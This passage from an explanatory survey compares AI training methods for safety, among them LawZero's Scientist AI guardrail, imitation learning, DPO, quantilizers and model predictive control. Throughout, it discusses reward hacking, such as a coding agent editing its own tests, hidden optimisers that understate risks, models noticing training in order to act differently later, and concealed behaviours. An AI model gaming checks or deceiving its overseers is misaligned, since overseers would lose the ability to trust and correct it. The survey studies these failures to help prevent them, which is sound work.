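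Small permitted increases can add up. If each of 100 released answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, and the increases added together, the odds would rise about 8,100-fold and the probability of harm would go from one in 10,000 to about 45%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They separately assume that the whole series of answers released under the ideal posterior stays within an overall limit, and leave it to whoever deploys the system to show that it does. The rule also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which might be wrong for a question about a medical emergency.

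Developers can describe the harm in ordinary language. Bengio considers this an advantage over guaranteed safe AI, discussed below, which needs a mathematical specification. If a description has several plausible readings, the Predictor should give some weight to each, making the guardrail more cautious.

The scaffold can apply the same test to another system's proposed actions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

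### Consequence-invariance and the RL it excludes

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never selects a system for the real-world effects of its outputs. The Predictor can learn to predict those effects, but neither its training objective nor the choice between saved versions of the network may depend on whether anyone likes them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery and unintended goals in current assistants to training that makes models "care" about the consequences of what they write.

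This rules out online RL that rewards a system for the effects of its answers. It also rules out RL from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them, and planning with a world model to improve future performance. Developers are also barred from choosing the version of the Predictor whose forecasts proved most accurate after release. A system rewarded for future accuracy could mislead people into giving it more computing power, or make the world easier to predict. Bengio suggests, as an extreme case, that the world would be much easier to predict if everyone were dead.

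The Predictor can still learn from records of what other agents did and what followed. It can also learn from the consequences of an earlier Predictor's answers, if a later training run includes them as ordinary data. However, if developers kept the training methods that produced predictors whose effects they liked best, they would again be selecting for consequences, this time between training runs.

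The definition allows some uses of a score. For example, a program could reward a model for correctly summing the primes below 20 by checking its answer against a fixed key. This seems compatible with consequence-invariance because the reward depends only on the answer. Rewarding a coding agent for passing tests that it can edit would not be compatible, because the reward then depends on what the agent does to its environment. The distinction between training that is consequence-invariant and training that is not therefore differs from the one between supervised learning and RL.

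Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. A consequence-invariant training process must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged.

One of their examples shows what consequence invariance would prevent a predictor from doing. A counter on a number line moves one step left or right at a time, and a published forecast influences the direction. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right comes true, so a predictor with a preference could steer the counter. To bring it to +10 from anywhere, the predictor would put the probability of a step to the right above 50% whenever the counter was below +10, including at both +5 and −5. But left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at +5 must push equally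 hard to the left at −5, and therefore cannot steer the counter to +10 from both positions. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 in place.

So the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues have not analysed. They also say that outside testing could hardly establish whether a training process meets the formal definition. An auditor would probably have to examine the training code.

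### The bound on dangerous predictors

An untrained network has no coherent goals, and the ideal posterior has no stake in outcomes. Training might still pass through a dangerous predictor on the way from one to the other. Bengio and colleagues count a predictor as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. Their central theorem is that, at every step of training,

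$$\Pr(\text{predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\;R_{\text{shell}}.$$

To define these terms, they sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that all the predictors in a band are about equally far from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase a band's fraction of dangerous predictors.

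The proof is short. If $B$ stands for a band, the probability of danger at step $t$ is

$$\sum_B \Pr\nolimits_t(\text{dangerous}\mid B)\,\Pr\nolimits_t(B) \;\le\; \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\,\Pr\nolimits_t(B) \;=\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}},$$

because the probabilities of the bands add up to one. The theorem therefore provides reassurance only if both numbers are small enough.

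The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harm requires the Predictor to underestimate the danger 20 separate times, and that one predictor in ten makes each mistake. If the mistakes are independent, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is $10^{-20}$. Even if training made dangerous predictors a million times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most $10^{-14}$.

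But if a single shared cause produces all 20 mistakes, one predictor in ten makes all of them and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is 0.1. A tenfold increase during training is then enough to raise the bound to 1, at which point it no longer rules anything out.

Bengio and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to make 10,000 mistakes across 100 users. If each mistake has a probability of one in a hundred and the mistakes are independent, the probability of making all of them is $10^{-20000}$. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence and that the real $R_{\text{shell}}$ could differ.

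A neural network's mistakes can easily share a cause, because it uses the same weights for every answer. A network that gave the same probability of harm whatever the chatbot proposed would never predict that a reply increased the danger. It would therefore let everything through, and that one defect would cause all 10,000 mistakes. Such a network would have a high training loss, and nobody sensible would deploy it, but $R_{\text{shell}}$ uses the worst band, however poor its predictors are. A refinement in the paper's appendix bounds each band separately, so poor predictors no longer affect the result once training has moved past their bands.

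The refinement also replaces independence with a geometric argument. In its simplest case, the predictors in a band are points on a $d$-dimensional sphere, and harm requires a large share of a predictor's error to lie in $m$ particular dimensions. The average share is $m/d$, and much larger shares are extremely rare. With invented values of $d = 1{,}000$ and $m = 10$, the average is 1%, and the formula gives a probability below $10^{-350}$ for a share of 50% or more. Real networks need not resemble a sphere. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that large shares can stop being rare if dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss and contain many networks.

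They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors if they happened to share some feature that it favours.

In the interview, Bengio explained the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do. This simplifies the theorem, which compares a trained predictor with random networks that have the same loss. Random networks with a loss as low as a good predictor's are extremely rare, and by definition they are good predictors too. The fact that a typical random network cannot do harm is therefore weak evidence that these networks cannot.

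These quantities would also be very hard to measure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one network in $10^{14}$ is dangerous would require sampling about 300 trillion networks without finding a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within a band, since finding many would refute a claim that they are rare. Finding none would not prove the claim, and they accept that confirming it would take a structural argument or a reliable way to sample from the band. The bound makes verification depend on the mathematics of the system's training rather than on its behaviour, and the crucial quantities in that mathematics are still unknown.

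Anyone who doubts that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small can rely on a weaker result. If training brings the Predictor close enough to the posterior, and the posterior's guardrail is adequate, the deployed system is safe. The result does not apply to a Predictor that is further from the posterior.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee concerns only goals that the Predictor might develop by itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, attacks on the Predictor through its queries, and interactions between several predictors.

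The guarantee also doesn't cover agents built on the Predictor, which Bengio plans to build. In the interview, he proposed using the Predictor to identify which action would probably achieve a user's goal without causing harm. An agent that searched hard for such actions might find ones whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as RL finds answers that a reward model overrates. Bengio called the fully adversarial case hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect. He would train the agent and the guardrail as a single network and keep the agent away from actions where the guardrail is uncertain. This requires reliable estimates of uncertainty, or at least a wide safety margin.

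LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports the narrower conclusion that the same training target serves both. Its argument for accuracy assumes unlimited data and computing power, and a cautious guardrail makes the system less useful whenever it withholds a harmless answer.

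### Learning causes and predicting its own effects

Critics of an earlier version of the proposal argued that a system cannot learn what causes what from observation alone. If people who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. An experimenter can find out which by assigning the drug at random, and an RL agent can also learn about causes by acting.

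The Predictor's training data would give it some evidence about causes, because it would include the results of experiments that people have already run and records of what other agents did. Bengio and colleagues also require causes to come before their effects, but they admit that their framework cannot distinguish some causal models that fit the data equally well. For questions that nobody has investigated, Bengio would use the Predictor to estimate which experiment would be most informative, subject to the guardrail. The complete system could then learn by intervening, but choosing experiments is a task for an agent, which the safety theorem does not cover.

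Another difficulty is that a published prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 10% if nobody forecasts one, and publishing a forecast of probability $q$ raises it to $0.1 + 0.8q$. A forecast of 10% would be wrong, because publishing it would raise the chance to 18%. Only a forecast of 50% would remain correct after publication. Critics of the earlier version feared that a system that ignored its own influence would make errors of this kind.

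In the 2026 design, the system instead predicts what would happen if it released a particular answer, and looks for an answer that would still be right after release. This separates predicting an effect from pursuing it. Sometimes several answers would be right. For example, if voters trusted the system enough, forecasting a win for either candidate might make that candidate win. The scaffold then has to choose between the answers by rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with less predicted harm. The forecast still influences the election, but whoever writes the rules controls that influence, rather than a goal hidden in the network. LawZero's overview describes evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

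### Unspoken beliefs and hidden optimisers

A network might represent information internally that its answers do not reveal. Getting the network to reveal it is a problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. This is difficult partly because a true answer can differ from an honest one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. Developers can reward true answers where they can check them, but this does not guarantee that the system will report its beliefs where they can't.

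Bengio and colleagues reply that their system's latent variables are statements in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. The Predictor also uses these statements to reach its answers, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This should make it harder to give a plausible explanation unrelated to the answer. They concede that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words. Such beliefs would not violate their definition of honesty, so a predictor could meet that definition even if its internal workings contained a warning that nobody had learned to read.

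The more dangerous possibility is that the network contains a hidden optimiser, a process that pursues its own goal. It might give coherent explanations but understate risks whenever that served its goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that the optimiser would have to either reveal its planning in its explanations or depart from the posterior on many safety questions. Training would penalise those departures, and the bound is meant to show that such patterns of departure are rare.

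Training penalises errors only in proportion to how often the relevant questions come up, so an optimiser that understated risks in a few unusual situations could still have a low average loss. Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to safety questions, which helps, but they still need the argument that dangerous patterns are rare within each band. A hidden optimiser might be very unlikely to arise, but because it could cause many mistakes at once, we cannot calculate its probability by multiplying the probabilities of those mistakes.

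### Experiments so far

The paper contains no experiments. LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which tested existing language models rather than a Scientist AI, but the page omits the July 2026 paper and may be incomplete. In that study, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could all easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two disturbances apart.

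Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, and a model might take this as a clue that it is being trained. A hidden optimiser could use that clue to behave differently after release. The study shows that models can detect the disturbance when asked about it, but not that they change their behaviour because of it.

LawZero plans to test its method in two ways. It would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also fine-tune larger existing models with the new objective and measure whether deception declines as training continues. The larger models would be more useful, but Bengio says the mathematical guarantee requires training from scratch. He estimates that a full-scale version would cost billions of dollars. LawZero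 had raised about $35 million from philanthropists at the time of the interview.

An early result complicates these plans. Bengio said that when LawZero fine-tuned open-weight models, even slightly and on any data, most of them scored worse on standard benchmarks. He suspects that the models' developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the new objective had made a model less capable, so LawZero still needs a fairer way to measure capability.

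## Learning from demonstrations instead of reward

LawZero's design is still unproven, but engineers already have simpler ways to train a system without rewarding its results. The simplest is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from recordings to predict what an expert would do in each situation. Training doesn't use a score, so it doesn't push the network towards cheats the expert never used. A checker can also measure how often the network's choices differ from the expert's, but a rate that is low in the situations the expert encountered may rise once the network is in control.

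### Why small errors compound

Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a driver who always keeps to the middle of the lane. A small mistake takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the network has no examples to imitate, so it is likely to make another. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derives a bound on how much these mistakes can add up.

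Let the task have $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the average rate at which the network disagrees with the expert in the expert's own situations. The chance that the network departs from the expert at least once is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is $T\epsilon$. After that it might do everything wrong, making at most $T$ mistakes. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \;\le\; T\epsilon \times T \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

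With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the network has at most a 10% chance of departing from the expert and makes at most 10 mistakes on average. Real tasks can come close to this bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence prediction problem with a formula that gives about 4.7 expected mistakes for the same values.

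Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the learner reaches. A first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then runs, and the expert records the right action for every situation it reached. The trainer adds these examples to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

The error rate $\epsilon$ is now measured in the situations the learner itself encounters. At each step the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$, and each error adds at most $u$, the extra loss from one wrong action if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The total is at most $uT\epsilon$, or 0.1 with the same figures and $u = 1$. If the expert cannot recover, for instance because the car has gone off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is no better than before. The comparison also assumes that the learner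 can reach the same $\epsilon$ in its own situations, which may be harder than the expert's.

The first bound requires about 100 times as much testing as the second. Suppose a tester wants to show that a cloned policy makes at most 0.1 expected mistakes in 100 steps. Under the first bound, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.00001. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 independent comparisons with the expert without a disagreement. The second bound requires about 3,000 comparisons, in situations that the finished policy produces. An engineer who can run the policy safely could skip the bounds and count its mistakes directly. But DAgger requires someone to run unfinished policies, so for a car or an aircraft the early rounds need a simulator or a human ready to take over.

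### When cloning does better or worse than the bound

The $T^2$ bound treats the error rate per step as given, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that this makes cloning look worse than it is. A longer demonstration gives a wrong candidate policy more chances to reveal itself. Training with the logarithmic loss, the one used in supervised fine-tuning, takes advantage of this. For a deterministic expert, and a learner that uses the same network at every step, the gap in performance is at most of order

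$$\frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

after $n$ demonstrations, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The older analysis has $T^2$ in place of $T$. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 100 steps, the new bound is about 1.4 and the old one about 138, constants aside. Since no policy can make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps, the old figure tells an engineer nothing.

Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, no method that questions the expert during training can improve on this. They also trained imitators for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the task. The analysis assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates.

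It also assumes that a learner can match the expert's actions exactly most of the time. This is reasonable for words or chess moves but not for steering angles, which are always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task. If it grew by 10% a step, it would be about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

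This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well destabilises one of the two systems. The result depends on the form of the policy, not the training algorithm, so it also covers offline RL.

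Simchowitz and colleagues also find ways around the problem. In their simulations, policies did much better when they committed to several actions at a time or chose actions with a suitable kind of randomness, both common techniques in robotics. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also solve the problem. But if the system itself may be unstable, no method using only ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. An engineer cloning a controller for an unstable aircraft therefore needs more than a low error rate on the recordings.

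### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger's analysis assumes that the learner can start again after a bad run, which a crashed car cannot do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption and describes an imitator that hands control to the demonstrator when it is uncertain.

The imitator keeps a set of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it considers the more probable ones, with a parameter $\alpha$ setting how improbable a hypothesis must be before the imitator ignores it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it:

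$$\pi^{i}(a) \;=\; \min_{\pi' \in \text{top set}} \pi'(a), \qquad \Pr(\text{ask}) \;=\; 1-\sum_a \pi^{i}(a).$$

Suppose two hypotheses remain. One assigns probability 0.9 to the driver braking and 0.1 to coasting, and the other assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, coasts with probability 0.1, and asks the driver with the remaining 0.3. If either hypothesis assigns zero probability to the driver accelerating here, the imitator won't accelerate.

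Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rare over time, and that the true hypothesis stays in the top set with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. While it stays there, any event that would have been sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, without anyone having to list the dangerous events in advance.

The last guarantee is numerically very weak. With two actions, $w = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, the formula gives no useful bound on an event's probability, even after a single step, unless the demonstrator's chance of causing it is below about $10^{-73{,}000}$. Performance in practice may be far better. In a toy example with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator recommended restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in roughly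 12,300 recommendations, and no client left.

The theorems also assume that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. The exact method is impractical for large models. But it entirely removes the pressure to exploit a score, and it queries the demonstrator in unfamiliar situations, where a cloned network just outputs a guess.

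### Distillation from a stronger model

For language models, the expert is often another model. Distillation trains a student model on the answers, or the token probabilities, of a teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is behaviour cloning, so the student has never practised recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this much as DAgger does. The student writes an answer, and the teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* turns the comparison into a reward for each token,

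$$r_t \;=\; \log \pi_T(y_t\mid c_t) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid c_t),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $c_t$ the text so far. A token to which the teacher gives probability 0.6 and the student 0.2 earns about 1.1, and one with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 earns about −1.4. As *DIAL-OPD* (2026) explains, training on this reward is a policy-gradient method, and several recent open-source language models use it. The goal is imitation, but the algorithm is RL.

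If training succeeded completely, the student would match the teacher and have nothing left to exploit, but training can fail before then. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports one teacher-student pair in which the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points and its behaviour closely matched the teacher's. In another pair, the student learned the teacher's preferences well but did not learn to reason like it, and its output collapsed into a narrow range of pathological answers that the teacher scored highly. Teachers can also misjudge ordinary answers. On some tasks in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), the teacher scored reasoning that ended in a wrong answer above reasoning that ended in the right one more than half the time. On-policy distillation therefore moves the optimisation pressure from the designers' score to the teacher's probabilities.

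### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no separate reward model to learn from its stored pairs of answers. It starts from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum given earlier, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) \;=\; \beta\,\big[\,\log Z(x)+\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

A standard model of human choice says that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise like any supervised one:

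$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

DPO thus has the same optimal policy as RL with a KL penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes that policy as the result of a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which outputs are good. If that evidence is mistaken, it does the same harm whichever algorithm fits it. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one three times out of four. The implied difference in reward is $\log 3$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. If the original model wrote one confident wrong answer for every 1,000 hesitant right ones, the new model would write about 59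 for every hesitant one.

DPO trains on stored comparisons, which removes the search for overvalued answers and lets an auditor read the data before training begins. But the loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer has changed relative to that of the rejected one. Training can therefore lower the probability of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability then goes to answers that nobody compared.

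### Decision transformers

A decision transformer is a network that learns to predict actions from recorded behaviour, given the situation and the total reward that followed. To use it, someone asks for a high total. Training is ordinary supervised prediction, but by Bayes' rule an ideal predictor would choose actions with probability

$$P(a\mid s,R) \;=\; \frac{P(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a)}{P(R\mid s)},$$

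where $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $R$ the requested total.

With a decision transformer, the pressure to exploit the score comes from requesting a high score rather than from training. The coding model cheats on 1% of its attempts, scoring 1.0, and works honestly on the rest, scoring 0.6. A decision transformer trained on its records would never cheat when asked for 0.6 and would always cheat when asked for 1.0. If a fifth of the honest attempts also scored 1.0, it would cheat about 5% of the time when asked for 1.0.

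Asking for a high total can also favour lucky actions over good ones. Suppose the records contain a safe action that always earns 5, and a gamble that earns 10 once in a hundred times and otherwise loses 1. A request for 10 always selects the gamble, because no other action ever earned 10, even though the gamble loses on average.

With this design, a checker can request low, medium and high totals and compare the results to see which behaviour goes with a high score in the records. The comparison is less informative above the highest recorded total, because the network has to extrapolate there.

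### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how strongly a system optimises its score. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might choose, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the paper in which Jessica Taylor proposed the method.

If $D(a)$ is the base probability of an action, a quantilizer chooses it with probability at most $D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

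$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost is. With the coding model as the base and $q = 0.1$, cheating rises from 1% to 10%, because the top tenth contains every cheating attempt. With $q = 0.01$, it rises to 100%. Picking the best of ten samples raises it to about 9.6%.

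This bound lets a tester use trials of the base policy to limit a quantilizer's failure rate. If the base policy completes three million trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about one in a million, so the rate for a 0.1-quantilizer is at most about one in 100,000. RL with a KL penalty has a similar but much looser bound. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$, it can make an output up to 485 million times more likely.

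MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply across decisions. An agent that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times more likely than it is under the base distribution. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over plans.

The bound also concerns harm that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the method gives the best guarantee when the score can overstate an action's true value by any amount but understate it only to a limited degree. If the score can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. Carey also compared quantilizers with RL agents in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. The RL agents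 exploited the score in all three tasks. For example, an agent rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of hopping. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than the RL agents, but plain imitation did somewhat better still in two of the tasks.

### When the base is itself an imitation

Quantilizers and KL penalties are only as safe as the policy they keep the AI close to. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitation of a trusted person is a poor choice for that policy. In an unfamiliar situation, a good Bayesian imitator cannot rule out actions that the person would never take, so it must give them some probability, which reward training can then increase.

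Their proof uses a hypothesis that the person behaves as observed until some event that has never happened, and pursues reward from then on. This fits the data exactly as well as the ordinary hypothesis that the person doesn't change. If describing the change takes 20 extra bits, the hypothesis has about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. An agent that switches to pursuing reward after the event then incurs a total KL penalty of at most about 14, however long it acts. With $\beta = 0.05$, that is equivalent to losing 0.7 units of reward. More demonstrations barely help, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

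Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show this failure exactly. But when they trained the language model Mixtral-8x7B with RL, it exploited the fact that the original model rarely rules out simple behaviour, with bad but not catastrophic results. They would prefer to use the imitator that asks for help as the base model, since it underestimates the probability of doubtful actions, but nobody can yet run it at this scale.

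### Whose behaviour the system copies

All these methods depend on where the examples come from. A model that imitates a reward-trained model can learn its ways of cheating. Some properties transfer more than others, but *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) concludes that distillation does not reliably prevent a teacher's hidden properties from passing to the student.

However, a student's uneven copying of its teacher may help someone checking for hidden behaviour. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) distilled models trained to keep secrets into the model they had started from. When asked, the students were significantly more likely than their teachers to admit the hidden behaviour, apparently because they had learned the behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. This advantage largely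 disappeared when teacher and student had different pretrained bases.

Human text reflects the wish to survive that worries Bengio, and it also records people lying and seeking power. A model that predicts this text well can reproduce such behaviour when a prompt elicits it. Defenders of imitation can reply that a faithful imitator misbehaves only about as often as its demonstrators would in the same situation, whereas reward can make a one-in-a-million behaviour the usual one. But this argument assumes that the imitation is faithful, and the internal workings of a cloned network are as hard to interpret as those of a network trained by reward.

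Developers can at least inspect demonstrations before training on them. A team building a lane-keeping controller could review every recording and discard the bad driving. Nobody can review all the trillions of words used to train a large language model, and text collected from the web now includes a good deal of writing by reward-trained models.

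## Planning with an explicit model and proving properties of the controller

A cloned network gives an engineer little to inspect except its behaviour. Control engineers have long used an alternative in which they write down a model of how the system responds to actions, an objective, and the limits the system must respect, and a computer calculates the best action from these. They can check the model, objective and limits separately, and can sometimes prove that the controller will never break a limit.

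### Model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the current state $x$ at each time step and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)+V_f(x_N)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0=x,\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in X,\quad u_k\in U,\quad x_N\in X_f.$$

Here $u_k$ is the action planned for step $k$, and the model $f$ predicts the next state. The stage cost $\ell$ measures how undesirable a state and action are, and $V_f$ estimates the cost after the last planned step. The sets $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and actions. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the new state and solves the problem again.

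The terminal set $X_f$ keeps the controller out of states from which it can no longer avoid failure. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 42 metres away. If its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs $20^2/(2\times5)=40$ metres to stop. A controller that checks for collisions only one second ahead could let the car keep its speed, because the car covers only 20 metres in that time. The car would then have 22 metres left and could not avoid a crash. To prevent this, every plan must end in $X_f$, which contains only states from which full braking would still stop the car in time.

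Engineers can prove by induction that the controller always respects its limits. They first find a simple backup rule $\kappa$, such as full braking, that respects the limits and keeps the system inside $X_f$ once it is there. If the controller has a valid plan now, it will also have one at the next step, namely the rest of the old plan followed by one action from $\kappa$. So if the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too. The proof holds even if the controller finds a valid plan that isn't the best one.

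To prove that the system also settles at its target, the engineer needs a terminal cost that falls fast enough under the backup rule:

$$V_f(f(x,\kappa(x)))-V_f(x)\;\le\;-\ell(x,\kappa(x))\quad\text{for all }x\in X_f.$$

Let $J^*(x_t)$ be the cost of the best plan at time $t$. The shifted plan no longer pays for the first step, and by this inequality the extra step at the end adds nothing overall. Therefore

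$$J^*(x_{t+1})\;\le\;J^*(x_t)-\ell(x_t,u_t).$$

If $\ell$ is positive everywhere except at the target, $J^*$ keeps falling until the system reaches it. A function that falls this way is a Lyapunov function, and finding one is the usual way to prove stability.

Both proofs assume that $f$ is exactly right. If engineers can bound its error, they can tighten the limits to allow for it. If a wet road might reduce the car's braking to 3 m/s², the controller must allow 67 metres to stop instead of 40. On ice, with braking of 1 m/s², the car needs 200 metres and the proof no longer applies.

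MPC optimises an objective without learning from a score, so it will still sacrifice anything that the objective and the limits leave out. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, considers hypothetical planners as capable as people and treats an inaccurate or incomplete goal as the main risk. He proposes having the agent plan in a model designed to differ from the real world. For example, an agent that plans as though its reward function will never change gains nothing by interfering with the people who change it. He uses this approach to design a stop button and an input terminal for correcting the agent's goal. An explicit model makes these designs possible, but having one does not by itself address the warning from Cohen and colleagues, which applies to long-term planners of every kind.

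### LeCun's proposal and learned world models

Nobody can write equations that describe how events in a kitchen or a conversation will unfold. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that a system should learn its world model by observation and then plan with it, much as an MPC controller does. In later talks he advised researchers to abandon RL in favour of MPC. He would use RL only when a plan does not produce the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the critic, a network that estimates future costs.

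LeCun would make such a system safe with guardrail objectives, which are costs that its designers fix and users cannot change. In simplified form, the system chooses the actions that minimise

$$C_{\text{task}}(\hat{x},u)+\sum_i \lambda_i\,G_i(\hat{x},u),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the predicted sequence of states, $G_i$ measures how badly a plan violates guardrail $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. A language model has learned to refuse certain requests and might fail to do so for an unusual one. A guardrail objective instead applies to every plan, whatever the user asked for.

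If violating a guardrail subtracts 10 from a plan's score but improves the task score by 12, the planner will violate it. Treating the guardrail as a hard limit, like $X$ in the MPC problem, prevents this tradeoff, but the planner still relies on its own predictions to detect violations. Suppose the planner chooses among 1,000 equally good plans, and the world model's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model will overestimate the score of the plan it ranks highest by about 3.2 on average. Planning can therefore exploit errors in a learned model just as RL exploits errors in a reward model, though an engineer can compare the world model's predictions with what happened.

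Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) is a test of the planning half of the proposal. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the system searched for movements whose predicted outcome resembled it. Without any reward or further training, it controlled arms in two laboratories it had never seen, and Meta reported that it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. This shows that planning with a learned model can work without reward. But there is no proof that the model's predictions are correct, and the system failed at least one time in five, which is far too often for a safety-critical controller.

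Researchers can prove more about much smaller learned models. A 2026 competition for network verifiers, described below, included a network with only 275 parameters that had learned to approximate a quadrotor's dynamics. The task was to prove that a neural controller would stabilise the quadrotor as modelled by this network.

### ACAS Xu

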